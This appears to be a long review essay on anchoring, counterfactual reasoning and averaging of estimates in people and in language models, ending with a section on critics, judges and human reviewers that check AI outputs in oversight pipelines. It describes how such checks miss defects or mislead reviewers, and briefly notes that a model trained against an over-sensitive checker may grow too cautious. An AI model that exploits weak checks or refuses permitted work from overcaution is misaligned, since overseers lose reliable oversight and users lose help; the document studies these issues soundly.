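Considering reasons for the other side might correct a judgment distorted by one-sided reasons. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) with people who held strong views on capital punishment. People tend to find a study more convincing when it supports their side. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference to this bias, but it shrank when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study as favorably if it had produced the opposite result. This counterfactual instruction is very specific, because it states which fact to change and which judgment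 to compare.

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the idea at car repair shops and dealerships. An experimenter showed a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car experts, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. He told each expert that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts then gave their own estimates. The other half first heard that a friend considered the price too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and had to give arguments against the price.

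| Suggested price | Average estimate without arguments | Average estimate after arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The arguments reduced the gap by two-thirds in a realistic setting where the experts could inspect the car. Each group had only 15 experts, and the reduction was barely statistically significant.

The friend's opinion may have affected the estimates separately from the arguments. The researchers consider whether the question made it polite to contradict the customer. They point out that the arguments also raised estimates after the low price, when a higher figure would hardly have offended the car's owner. That answers the worry about politeness, but a mechanic who hears that somebody considers 5,000 marks too high could still treat that opinion as evidence and go lower, whatever arguments he comes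 up with.

Less anchoring doesn't always mean more accuracy either. An independent expert valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. After the arguments, the average error of the two group estimates fell from 522 marks to 344 when measured against the lower valuation, but rose from 1,459 to 1,544 when measured against the higher one. Most of the experts' estimates were already low, so arguments against the high price moved them further from the higher valuation.

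In the election study, listing reasons against an event lowered estimates without significantly weakening the effect of the anchor. Considering the opposite may therefore offset an anchor's bias by shifting estimates the other way. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if someone wrongly believes that an anchor has influenced them.

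In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman had people explain one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging what would happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the two were not opposites, but only if the second was plausible.

This seems to conflict with Tetlock's results, where extra scenarios did harm. The difference may lie partly in what the researchers measured. Suppose explaining one outcome raises the probability people give it by 15 points, and explaining a rival outcome does the same for the rival. The added preference for the first outcome disappears, but if people state the two probabilities separately, the total is 30 points higher.

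### When alternatives backfire

The number of alternatives matters too, because people notice how hard it is to think of them. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), which looked at hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. A common remedy is to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Participants who had to list ten such ways showed more hindsight bias than those who had to list two.

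Ten alternatives contain more reasons for doubt than two, so the content of the lists can't explain the result. The researchers propose that people found ten hard to produce and took the difficulty as a sign that things could hardly have gone differently. People also rely on ease or difficulty when they judge small committees to be more numerous, but here the instruction itself creates the difficulty.

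A second experiment kept the number of thoughts the same and had some participants furrow their brows as they wrote, to create a feeling of effort. Furrowing their brows also increased hindsight bias. That result deserves more caution, because in 2016 a group of 17 laboratories failed to reproduce a better-known finding about facial expressions, that holding a pen between the teeth makes cartoons seem funnier.

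The car experts show how quickly people can run out of arguments. They produced 2.67 arguments on average against a price of 5,000 marks, but only 1.33 against 2,800, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. If someone had asked them for ten arguments against 2,800, the difficulty of finding them might have convinced the experts that the price was about right.

Counterfactuals can also interfere with learning from experience. In *Learning Inhibition in the Monty Hall Problem* (2011), Petrocelli and Harris studied a game with a prize behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player can stay or switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, since it loses only when the first pick was right. Many people prefer to stay even after playing repeatedly.

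A player who switches and loses may think, "If only I had stayed, I would have won." Petrocelli and Harris found that such thoughts came more readily after losing by switching than after losing by staying, and that they hindered learning. Over 30 rounds, a player who always switches wins about 20 and loses about 10. After each loss, the player is right that staying would have won that round, but always staying would have won only about 10 of the 30. The counterfactual changes one decision and keeps the prize where it was, but a good strategy has to work across all the places the prize could have been.

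Petrocelli, Seta and Seta found a similar problem with repeated stock-market decisions in *Dysfunctional Counterfactual Thinking* (2013). Participants learned less from their results when the experiment drew attention to what could have happened instead.

### Averaging instead of replacing

A second judgment can be useful even if it is worse than the first. For *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate on average, but the mean of the two was more accurate than either one. When people guessed again immediately, averaging their two guesses helped about a tenth as much as averaging their first guess with another person's. After three weeks it helped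 about a third as much, presumably because people remembered less of their first answer. Steegen and colleagues (2014) confirmed the basic benefit of averaging in a preregistered replication.

Averaging a first and second forecast works when their errors partly cancel. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and someone forecasts 60% at first and 30% on reflection. The errors are +10 and −20 points, and the average forecast of 45% is only 5 points off. Replacing the first forecast with the second would raise the avoidable part of the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.04, while averaging the two would lower it to 0.0025.

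More generally, if the first estimate is too high by $e$, the average of the two estimates is more accurate than the first whenever the second estimate's error is between $-3e$ and $e$. The second estimate can be up to three times as far off if it errs in the other direction. If it is further off in the same direction, averaging increases the error.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tried to make the errors differ. Participants estimated the dates of historical events, then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether those reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for them than for people who simply estimated again. White and Antonakis (2013) disputed how the improvement was measured, so the advantage of these instructions is less certain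 than the benefit of averaging.

The instruction resembles a self-critique prompt that presumes a mistake, but here the first estimate keeps half of the weight. That gives the second one room to be worse. As with an LLM judge's two scores, the benefit of averaging depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors. Let $r$ be the typical size of the second error relative to the first, using the square root of the mean squared error. If the first estimate has a mean squared error of 1, the average has

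$$\frac{1+r^2+2\rho r}{4}$$

This is below 1 when $r^2+2\rho r<3$, which sets a limit on how inaccurate the second estimate can be:

| Similarity of the errors ($\rho$) | Second error must be less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the first |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times the first |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times the first |

Suppose a plain second guess is 5% worse than the first, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho=0.9$. Averaging the two lowers the mean squared error by only about 0.2%. A deliberately different guess might be 20% worse but have $\rho=0.5$. Replacing the first guess with it would raise the mean squared error by 44%, but averaging the two would lower it by 9%.

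## Whether the human mechanisms apply to language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could reproduce a human bias without sharing the process behind it. For example, if people who see a high number tend to write high estimates, a model trained on their writing may do the same. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism. A stronger test is to work out what an explanation of the human bias predicts for a model, then look for cases where that prediction could fail.

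The research on people suggests four predictions about reflection prompts:

| Finding in people | Prediction for a model | What a direct test would compare |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number pulls estimates towards itself | An irrelevant number in the prompt shifts the answer | Answers after a high and a low number |
| People adjust too little from starting points they produce themselves | The model's own first answer pulls harder than the same number from elsewhere | The same number under two labels |
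| Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely | Describing how an event could happen raises its probability | Forecasts with and without a one-sided story |
| Arguing against an anchor weakens it | Asking for reasons against an anchor brings high and low answers closer | The gap with and without the request |

Researchers have tested the first prediction many times. The evidence on the other three is more indirect.

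### How common anchoring is

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 estimation questions, and tested 11 models on it in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. For 60 of the questions, the model first answered whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number, then gave an estimate. For the other 40, the prompt began with an unrelated number, such as the number of socks in a drawer.

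For the two-step questions, they measured anchoring with an index from human research:

$$\text{A-Index} = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}}-\text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that they moved the estimates as far apart as the anchors. One question asks how much water avocado farming uses each year, with anchors of 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres. With hypothetical median estimates of 5 and 8, the index would be $3/7.2$, or about 0.42. The researchers counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference between the estimates was statistically significant. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

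The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to 61% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models had average indices of 0.28 to 0.34, below the usual human range. They also reacted much less to unrelated numbers. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 33% of the two-step questions but only 5% of the others.

The selective retrieval account predicts this difference, because only the two-step questions make the model compare the anchor with the quantity. But a model might also treat a number in a question about avocados as a hint from the person asking. That would be a reasonable guess about the conversation rather than a failure of memory.

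The results for unrelated numbers are also harder to interpret, because for these questions the researchers counted any significant average change of more than 20%, in either direction. Some of the changes could therefore have been away from the anchor.

### Anchoring in output probabilities

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring using the probabilities that language models assign to possible answers. The method calculates how likely a model is to answer 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%, then averages these answers, weighted by their probabilities. This can reveal a shift that would not show up in a single written answer. The questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment but asked about other groups of countries, since the models might have memorised the original.

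The six models were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised the average answer, typically by about 7 percentage points. The difference in the original experiment was 20 points, though that figure comes from people's actual answers to one question.

Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities by comparing every combination of the prompt's other three parts with and without the anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor often raised the model's estimate while appearing to contribute less than the lower one.

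An anchor can raise the average contribution without changing the estimate, because the study averages the contribution over all 101 possible answers. Suppose an anchor doubled the probability of every percentage from 0% to 100% and made other replies less likely. Its average contribution would rise, but the estimate would stay the same. Valencia-Clavijo says the method doesn't identify the internal process that produces anchoring, or show that it resembles the human one.

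### Where in the network the anchor acts

Huang, Bie and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on anchored questions, ran it again with noise added to key words, and then restored the original internal values for one word at one layer at a time. If restoring a word's values brought back the original output, the word mattered at that layer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. The researchers concluded that anchoring is "shallow", but they traced it in only one model and on ten questions.

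In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions to look for the internal connections that carry an anchor's influence in two versions each of a Llama and a Qwen model. The influence was concentrated in the early layers of the Llama models, which agrees with the SynAnchors result. In the Qwen models it was concentrated in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not shallow in every language model.

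Within each model, about two-thirds of the most important connections for low anchors were also among the most important for high anchors. This overlap fits a general process that shifts probability towards whatever number is in the prompt. It fits less neatly with selective retrieval, since high and low anchors should trigger retrieval of different facts. But the same connections could carry different facts, so the overlap doesn't rule retrieval out. The prompts also gave a number from a slot machine without asking for the comparison that retrieval is supposed to depend on.

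A better test would repeat the Brandenburg Gate experiment, where an anchor for one dimension had little effect on estimates of another, with a language model. If the model's estimates move towards any recent number, an anchor for the gate's height should shift its estimate of the width about as much as its estimate of the height.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect biases in a model's internal activity with 97.8% accuracy. However, the classifiers distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it, so they may mostly have detected the instruction. Directly changing the activity reduced biased responses by 26–32%, which is a more convincing result. It shows that the activity affects behaviour, but the cause of the bias may still differ from the cause in humans.

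### Whether more reasoning weakens the anchor

If models anchor because they adjust too little, more reasoning should weaken the effect, but it may not if they anchor because they retrieve information selectively. In SynAnchors, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, which seems to support the adjustment explanation. But they also differ from the other models in size and training, and DeepSeek-R1's rate of 25% was only slightly below GPT-4o's 27%.

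*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning from the same four families. Seven models read 30 management scenarios covering six biases, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant change, such as an added number. Anchoring shifted the answers of all seven models in the same direction as in humans, by about 16% of the answer scale.

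More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. The cleanest test is Claude Haiku 4.5, because Kraishan could run it with reasoning off or with an average of about 600 tokens of reasoning. Its biases stayed about the same size overall. Across the four model families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the difference could be due to chance. Only five scenarios tested anchoring, so the study could have missed a modest improvement there.

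Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction in models as in people. Framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a prompt describes gains or losses, reliably ran in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a failing decision also leaned that way. If models had acquired human mental shortcuts as a set, more of these biases should have matched.

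### The model's own answer, and arguments against the anchor

Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several ways of reducing anchoring in two small models. One was an ordinary reflection prompt, "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer." In another, the model worked out how it would judge the question without the reference value, then answered again.

| Anchored questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
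|---|---|---|
| No extra prompt | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Rethink the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking the models to rethink made anchoring slightly more common in both. The added influence of the first answer could explain this increase, but so could the original anchor, which was still in the conversation. The earlier experiments that placed the same error in either the model's own text or a user's message come closer to testing this directly. They found that the model's own text had more influence, but they used false statements and wrong steps rather than estimates.

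Setting independent criteria is related to considering the opposite, but the prompt doesn't ask for reasons why the anchor is wrong. It worked well where the model had compared the anchor with the quantity, reducing the share of two-step questions on which Llama was anchored from 38% to 19%. With unrelated numbers, it increased the share of anchored answers from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Perhaps the instruction to set a number aside drew the model's attention to one it would otherwise have ignored.

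Kraishan took nearly the opposite approach and told models to restate every number before answering. This lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). In *CogBias*, prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates, so the result doesn't show the effect on anchoring alone. None of these prompts had models argue against a specific number, as the car experts did with a price.

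### Hindsight and anchoring in current models

The human research predicts that a model will give a higher probability to an event it has just described. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested the related effect of telling a model the outcome. A model read about a situation and estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, it was told that the outcome had occurred, then asked to ignore this and estimate the probability from the situation alone.

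The second estimate was lower in all four model configurations that qualified for this test, whereas hindsight bias would have raised it. The models may have overcorrected. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. The study doesn't establish the cause, though, and learning that something happened is different from making up a story about how it could happen.

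The study was designed mainly to compare a single estimate with five weighted estimates in one response. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published 45 planned tests, each with a smallest effect worth caring about. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than its preset minimum, and it was harmful. After gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had happened, the correct probability was 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answer about ten points further from 100%. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about four points.

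At least six of the 11 confirmations concern changes other than asking for more estimates, such as asking about related statements together or separately.

The anchoring part of the study used a version of the SynAnchors index based on ratios. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so the high one was 2.25 times the low one. An index of $a$ means that the high-anchor estimate was typically $2.25^a$ times the low-anchor estimate. These are the results for numbers that the prompt described as random:

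| Model | Index with one estimate | High estimate relative to low | Index with five estimates | High estimate relative to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 2.15 times | 0.338 | 1.32 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 1.03 times | 0.197 | 1.17 times |

Qwen3-8B almost copied the anchors when it gave one estimate, and giving five estimates greatly reduced the anchoring. gpt-oss-120b showed little anchoring with one estimate, and giving five seems to have added some. These results are descriptive and did not come from the confirmatory tests.

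GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed little anchoring on random numbers. Jhang dropped the confirmatory anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash because these models could already answer too many of the questions. Many of the questions came from SynAnchors, whose creators had chosen facts they expected models to be unable to recall. An anchor has little effect when a model can recall the answer, so the rates in SynAnchors probably overstate how often current models anchor on factual questions. Models can't recall a forecast or a quality score the way they recall a fact, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found that prior scores influenced LLM judges.

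### Why five estimates are not five opinions

When Vul and Pashler averaged two guesses from the same person, the benefit came from errors that partly cancelled. Five estimates in one response are unlikely to cancel as well, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in view. The probability of the whole list is

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P(x_5\mid x_1,\ldots,x_4)$$

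whereas five independent answers would have the probability $P(x_1)P(x_2)\cdots P(x_5)$. If the first estimate is too high, the model may simply spread the other four around it.

In Jhang's example about a keen birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated a 2% chance that the man drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When it had to give five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates look like one opinion with a margin of error.

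If $m$ estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average, relative to that of a single estimate, is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

Averaging five estimates would cut the error variance by 80% if their errors were independent, but by only 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. People's repeated guesses are correlated too, though a delay between them seems to help.

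Asking for a list can also change the estimates. In a follow-up experiment on probability problems, asking models for a weight with each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points, almost entirely because the request led them to write different estimates. Using those weights to calculate the average, instead of weighting all the estimates equally, changed the error by only 0.05 points.

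### Judging what would have happened without a policy

Researchers can check the answers to some counterfactual questions. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 policies and other events whose effects economists and social scientists have measured by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. It classifies each result as obvious, ambiguous or counterintuitive. In one counterintuitive case, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because the fine felt like a fee for extra time.

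Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions under five different prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. When the models had to predict the direction of the effect, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases and 13.8 points on counterintuitive ones. Reasoning therefore helped in both groups, although the paper calls the smaller gain on counterintuitive cases a paradox.

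The starting scores don't explain the difference. Counterintuitive cases went from 70% to 83.8%, so reasoning removed a little under half of the errors. The published averages imply that obvious cases also started at 70% to 73% and ended above 96%, so reasoning removed nearly all of those errors. The paper suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it, much as people adjust too little from an anchor. The comparison is plausible, but the study doesn't trace the reasoning to check it. Only eight of these cases were counterintuitive, and human annotators agreed only modestly on which cases belonged in that group.

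A false claim reduced accuracy far more than intuition did. When the prompt included the claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect, accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 72% to 34%. This resembles anchoring, although a report of expert agreement is a better reason to change one's mind than the wheel spin used in a classic anchoring experiment.

### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

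In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning hurts models on six tasks from psychology where it hurts people. They predicted that it would hurt a model only if the model shared the limit that makes deliberation harmful for people. The table shows how GPT-4o did when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

| Task | Why thinking can hurt people | GPT-4o, direct → with reasoning |
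|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | The pattern is hard to put into words | 87.5% → 64.4% correct |
| Recognise a face among similar ones | Words describe faces poorly | 64.0% → 51.2% correct |
| Learn categories that have exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | 2.9 → 12.5 rounds needed |
| Notice that two statements conflict | Explaining how both could be true makes this seem possible | 53.2% → 93.9% correct |
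| Judge when water will spill from a tilted cup | Imagining the movement works better than words | 38% → 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | 80% → 87% correct when the best was clearest |

Reasoning hurt on the first three tasks, where using words or looking for general rules limits performance. In the third task, for example, the model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. The correct answers from earlier rounds stayed in the conversation. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually sorted every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80% feature.

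People do badly on the apartment task because they see 48 facts for one second each and can't remember them all. A model can reread every fact, and reasoning helped most of the models.

Of the tasks here, the one with conflicting statements comes closest to testing whether explaining something makes it seem more plausible to a model. One of the prompts asked the model to explain the inconsistency before judging it, as in the human experiment. GPT-4o improved greatly, but it had been close to guessing without reasoning, so it had little accuracy to lose. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. A 2024 preprint of the study reported no negative effects on the last three tasks as a group. The published version more accurately describes the effects as mixed.

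Some of the human effects are also less well established than others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that describing a face straight after seeing it lowered correct identifications by 4 points across 31 laboratories, compared with 22 to 25 points in the original experiments. The effect was close to its original size when the laboratories used the original timing.

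Liu, Geng and colleagues used models from 2024. Newer results show that reasoning can still hurt performance, but the tasks weren't matched to human experiments. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did worse on some letter-string tasks with its reasoning mode on, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models did better than standard ones on four of six benchmarks but worse on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task.

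### Where the comparison breaks down

People who had to list ten ways that events could have gone differently seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as evidence against those alternatives. As far as anyone knows, a model has no feeling of effort. If asking for ten alternatives makes its judgment less accurate, the cause is more likely to be something in the text, such as weak or invented reasons near the end of the list. One could check by giving the model a finished list of the same ten reasons. This would spare a person the effort of producing them, but a model would have almost the same text as if it had written the list itself.

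Memory differs even more between people and models. A person who reconsiders a forecast after three weeks remembers the first one only vaguely. A model whose first answer is still in the conversation rereads it word for word, however much time has passed. But a developer can also start a new conversation without the first answer. Psychologists can't erase a participant's memory of an anchor, so human research relies on warnings and counterarguments to weaken its effect.

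A restarted model still has the same training, so it can make the same mistake again. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, each model answered every question ten times in separate runs. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9% on the counterintuitive cases where models had to predict the direction, because most of the wrong answers were to questions that a model got wrong in nearly every run.

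## When reflection helps or hurts in checking AI outputs

In an oversight pipeline, models or people run a sequence of checks to decide whether to accept, revise or escalate an AI output. A developer can add a reflective step at several points. A model that simply tries again tends to repeat its mistakes, so the value of each reflective step depends largely on what new information it adds.

| Reflective step | What it adds |
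|---|---|
| A model reviews its own output | Another reading, but no new facts unless the model runs a test or looks something up |
| A judge reviews its own verdict | Another reading of the output, with the earlier verdict as a possible anchor |
| A separate critic advises a human reviewer | Specific claims that the reviewer can check, using knowledge and tools the critic may lack |
| A model criticises and revises answers to produce training data | The written principles or human examples that guide the critique |

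Critique during training has the most lasting effects, because the model learns from the revised answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its responses according to a short list of principles, then trained it on the revisions. This largely removed direct human supervision of harmlessness, so the principles had to supply information that human labels would otherwise have provided.

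A critic that suits training may not suit human reviewers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer at OpenAI. They argue that checks used in training can be over-sensitive, since catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Avoiding false alarms matters more in a reviewer for working programmers. Even in training, though, a model rewarded for satisfying an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious.

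### Critics that help people find flaws

It is usually easier to check whether a reported bug is real than to find one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model, which they could use or edit. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Reviewers who saw the critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

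The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted reviewers. Assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

All of those summaries had a flaw, so they can't show whether the critiques led people to reject good work. For ordinary model-written summaries, the share that reviewers criticised rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reviewers may have become more accurate, more suspicious or both, but the experiment had no independent assessment of these summaries to determine which.

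Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one the model rated most helpful. Choosing the best of several revisions made without a critique seemed to work at least as well, and small models gained little from either method.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the approach to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT, mostly on programs in which contractors had planted bugs. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems than the contractors did.

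Contractors then worked in teams with CriticGPT, deleting, editing or adding to its comments. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than people working without it. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that another trainer preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. It also notes that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

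McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison exaggerates how much reading a critique helps, because people saw critiques only for answers the critic had flagged. In about three-quarters of cases, reviewers didn't think the reported problem made a substantial difference.

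### More accurate or only more suspicious?

A model asked for a review will usually find something to criticise. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed flawed claims, and one of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews. Every review raised some concern, but only 44 identified the actual flaw. The other 56 might have made a reader doubt a flawed claim for a reason other than its actual flaw.

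An experiment on whether assistance makes people more accurate needs cases where the assistant is wrong as well as cases where it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks facts by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters.

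The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output. On these hard sentences, raters who saw only search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate where the model's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate where the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters where it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of assistance tested, only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy.

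These raters relied too much on a verdict that could favour acceptance or rejection. A critic that only reports faults would push people towards rejection, so people who relied on it too much would reject good work. Jain and colleagues didn't test that kind of critic, but their results suggest giving reviewers the evidence for a criticism without a verdict.

Later, when raters from the same pool had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and the version with the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

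Critiques can also make reviewers' opinions less independent. In a study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but if a shared critique does bring reviewers closer together, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

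Data from working systems are harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but a programmer might make a needless change or ignore a correct warning. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared comments from several code reviewers with a list of known issues. The paper's own system found 12–20% of the issues, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. Two versions of Claude Code found 23–29% of the issues, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. Some unmatched comments may be valid, but a programmer would have to read them all to find out.

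### When a less accurate judge is worth using

A fault-finding prompt can lower a judge's accuracy and still be worth using. Suppose 2% of a system's 10,000 outputs are defective. A judge without that prompt catches 70% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. When told to find flaws, it catches 85% and wrongly flags 15%. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured similar trade-offs.

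| | Plain judge | Fault-finding judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 140 | 170 |
| Defects missed | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 |
| Good outputs accepted | 9,310 | 8,330 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of flagged outputs that are defective | 22% | 10% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a judge that accepted everything would score 98%. The fault-finding prompt catches 30 more defects and raises 980 more false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are defective, $\Delta r$ the increase in the catch rate and $\Delta f$ the increase in the false alarm rate, the number of extra false alarms for each extra defect caught is

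$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta r}=\frac{0.98\times0.10}{0.02\times0.15}\approx33$$

The less accurate judge is worth using if missing a defect is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% of the outputs were defective, missing a defect would only need to be more than 2.7 times as bad.

The comparison has to use the extra defects caught and the extra false alarms raised, because averages can mislead. Suppose missing a defect is as bad as raising ten false alarms. The fault-finding judge catches 30 more defects than the plain judge but raises 33 more false alarms for each one, so the team should keep the plain judge. The fault-finding judge's average is only 8.6 false alarms per defect because it includes the defects the plain judge already catches, which are most of the total, at 3.5 false alarms each.

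If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the 30 extra catches take about 163 hours of work, or nearly five and a half hours each. That is cheap for a security hole in a payment system and expensive for a typo in an internal memo. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the extra defects as real, the price rises to 41 false alarms each. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the same costs for each comment their reviewer might make. They want comments that maximise

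$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Whether a review comment is worth making depends on the expected savings if it is correct, the effort of checking it, and the expected damage if it is wrong. The review tool's developers deliberately accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for more reliable comments, because people stop using a tool that gives too many unreliable ones. If a fault-finding prompt leads reviewers to skim the warnings, they could miss more defects than the prompt helps them find.

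Real prompts can have much worse trade-offs than the invented one. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, Jin and Chen's explain-and-fix prompt led GPT-4o to reject 267 more correct programs than the yes-or-no prompt did, and to accept about 19 fewer buggy ones. If 2% of the programs were buggy, GPT-4o would reject about 690 more correct programs with the explain-and-fix prompt for each extra bug it caught.

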